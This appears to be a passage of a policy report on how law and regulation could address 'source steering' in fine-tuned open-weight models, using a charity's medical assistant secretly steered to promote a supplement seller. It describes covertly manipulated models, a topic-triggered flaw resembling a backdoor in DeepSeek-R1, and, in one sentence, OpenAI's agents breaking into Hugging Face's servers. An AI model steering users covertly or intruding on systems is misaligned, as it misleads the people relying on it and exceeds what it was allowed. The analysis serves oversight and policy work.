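US federal policy has mostly encouraged open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported them, and the Department of Energy now promotes them through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. An executive order issued that month required federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and whose developers have not deliberately built in partisan judgements. This is close to a rule about source steering, but it covers only government purchases, so it would not apply to a charity or a supplement seller.

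California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The charity's base model was trained with about 1/140 of that number. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and misleading citations would hardly ever qualify.

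California counts the compute used for both the original training and later fine-tuning, while the EU's one-third test counts only the compute used for the modification. Somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model whose training had already passed 10²⁶ operations might therefore count as a frontier developer in California, even if the fine-tuning was brief. A small organisation would still be exempt from the duties that apply only to large companies.

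New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets developers of the largest models, and the charity would be far too small to be covered. In Illinois, a modifier should check whether the state's frontier law counts someone who only alters a model as its developer, and whether size or revenue thresholds exempt small organisations.

### Undisclosed advertising

Consumer-protection law fits source steering better because it concerns what people are led to believe, whatever technology is involved. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove the business meant to deceive anyone. Under its endorsement guidance, people who endorse a product should also disclose payments their audience would not expect.

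Suppose the supplement seller pays the uploader to make the medical model recommend its capsules. The woman who takes warfarin then sees an advertisement that looks like independent advice from a health charity. The seller and the uploader would both have reason to worry about legal liability, even though the model is tiny by the standards of AI law. EU law bans traders from hiding payments for a higher place in search results, though a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result.

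The charity's own position is less certain, because the FTC has limited power over genuine non-profit organisations, but state attorneys general can often act against them. If the charity promises on its website that the assistant "recommends only reliable medical sources", a regulator could compare that promise with the assistant's answers. The charity should promise only what it tests. For example, it could explain how it chooses sources and admit that the assistant can make mistakes.

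These rules work less well when nobody has paid for the steering or made a false promise. A model that learned a preference from a cheap set of training articles might mislead people just as badly, but a regulator would have no hidden payment to uncover. It can also be hard to prove where a preference came from. The charity's signed files, saved pages and paired tests would then be useful evidence and might show that the charity had taken reasonable care.

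### China's standards for open models

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and to tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. Such a warning would have helped the charity, which could easily have assumed that someone else was checking the medical version. But these are recommendations, and they leave open who is responsible after a stranger modifies a model, a question Tse and colleagues consider unsettled everywhere.

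China also has binding rules on what public AI services may say. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". A developer can comply by training a model to favour official accounts, so the law itself may encourage source steering. The Manhattan Institute cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This happened even when testers downloaded the weights and asked in English, so running a model on one's own computer does not remove what its developer trained into it. The tests measured what the models said about political topics, not which sources they cited.

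### The letter from more than 70 companies

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, help defenders keep up with attackers and let outsiders find and repair flaws. An incident at Hugging Face that month supports their case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on closed models blocked the company's investigators because their requests looked like attacks. The company finished the analysis with an open-weight Chinese model.

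The argument about outside scrutiny is particularly strong for source steering. Schuster and colleagues could measure source preferences because open-weight models let them read the probabilities behind each answer. The charity can compare its medical model with the base model for the same reason. Providers of hosted models can also steer them toward certain sources, as the instruction to Grok showed. If a few hosted models answered most people's questions, one such instruction would affect millions of people.

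The letter is less convincing on repair. Outsiders can discover that a medical fine-tune favours a seller, but they cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers may also never examine an obscure medical model with a few hundred users.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a blog post disputing the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wrote, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true."

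The best evidence for this view comes from misuse that a provider can detect. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because it runs the model. If the same people had used a downloaded model, its developer would probably never have known. If a model helped even one person build such a weapon, the result could be catastrophic, so it is reasonable to give up some openness to prevent that.

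This argument is weaker for source steering. A provider that discovers a bias toward one publisher can correct it for every customer, but its filters would probably not detect a polite answer with a link to a shop. A provider may also have commercial reasons to favour certain sources, and its customers cannot inspect the weights to find out. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells access to closed models. Many of the companies that signed the letter also have an interest, because they sell chips, computing or services that open models make more valuable.

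### Export controls, licensing and a safe harbour

Export controls limit who can receive a technology abroad. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The episode shows that controls can work quickly on hosted models, but can also seriously disrupt access for ordinary customers. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

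Controls before the release of an exceptionally capable model may help prevent its use for weapons or cyberattacks, but source steering has no comparable point of control. Models with 8 billion parameters are already public worldwide, and an attacker can steer one on a consumer graphics card. The supplement seller may also live in the same country as the people it misleads and therefore export nothing.

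A licensing system would require developers to get official permission before publishing certain weights. Its supporters can point out that release is irreversible, so a check beforehand is far more useful than one afterwards. In the United States, however, courts might treat weights as speech protected by the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case weights are speech.

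Those protections would matter even more if a government licensed models according to the sources they favour. Officials can test whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent without taking a view on public debate. But they would have to decide how credible each newspaper is to judge whether a model relies too much on one of them. A government could use that power to punish its critics, so licensing would be a dangerous remedy for steering even if courts allowed it.

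The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour that would protect AI companies from competition-law claims. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. American businesses could then plan around American models instead of relying on Chinese ones. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

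This proposal covers steering more than the others do, because it lists propaganda and covert manipulation among the risks of Chinese models. The institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. This behavior resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic, but it could also be a side effect of political training. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state planting a backdoor in a Chinese model.

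More American releases would give deployers a wider choice of base models, and the independent evaluations could include a test of source preferences. But neither would address later changes to a model. The person who turned the base model into a medical model could steer an American model just as easily. American models also have source preferences, as Khan and colleagues showed in their news experiments.

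Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. Agencies that need customised models would also favour secure American open models when buying. Hedlin's strongest point is that a US ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese open models, and American researchers would lose the chance to spread better safeguards through models that people want to use.

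| Proposal | Effect on weapons and cyber misuse | Effect on source steering |
|---|---|---|
| Keep open release legal | Defenders and attackers both get capable models | Outsiders can measure and compare preferences; nobody can recall steered copies |
| Keep the most capable models closed | Providers can spot misuse and ban users | Providers can correct a bias quickly, but customers must trust them not to add one |
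| Export controls | Could delay foreign access before release | Almost none, because small models are already public |
| Licensing | Could stop a dangerous release | Risks giving officials control over which sources models favour |
| Safe harbour or advance payments | More open models that have passed safety checks | Better base models if the checks cover source choice; no control over modifiers |

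### A duty to disclose changes

The charity's main difficulty is that a stranger changed the model without explaining how, and none of these proposals addresses that directly. A narrower rule could require anyone who publishes a modified model to name the original, describe the new training data and declare any payment from an organisation the model might recommend. This would resemble the limited duty the EU places on those whose modifications exceed a compute threshold, but it would apply regardless of compute and require far less paperwork.

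If each statement took an hour, the makers of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives would have spent about 151,000 hours in total, but only an hour on each model. Hosting sites already provide space for a description at upload and could ask for the statement there. Some hobbyists would resent being asked, and others might move to sites that did not ask.

An uploader could still lie, or might not know that the training data had created a preference. But a consumer regulator could prove that a statement about payment was false more easily than it could prove what is hidden in 8 billion weights. The charity can already refuse any model that comes without a statement, even if no law requires one.
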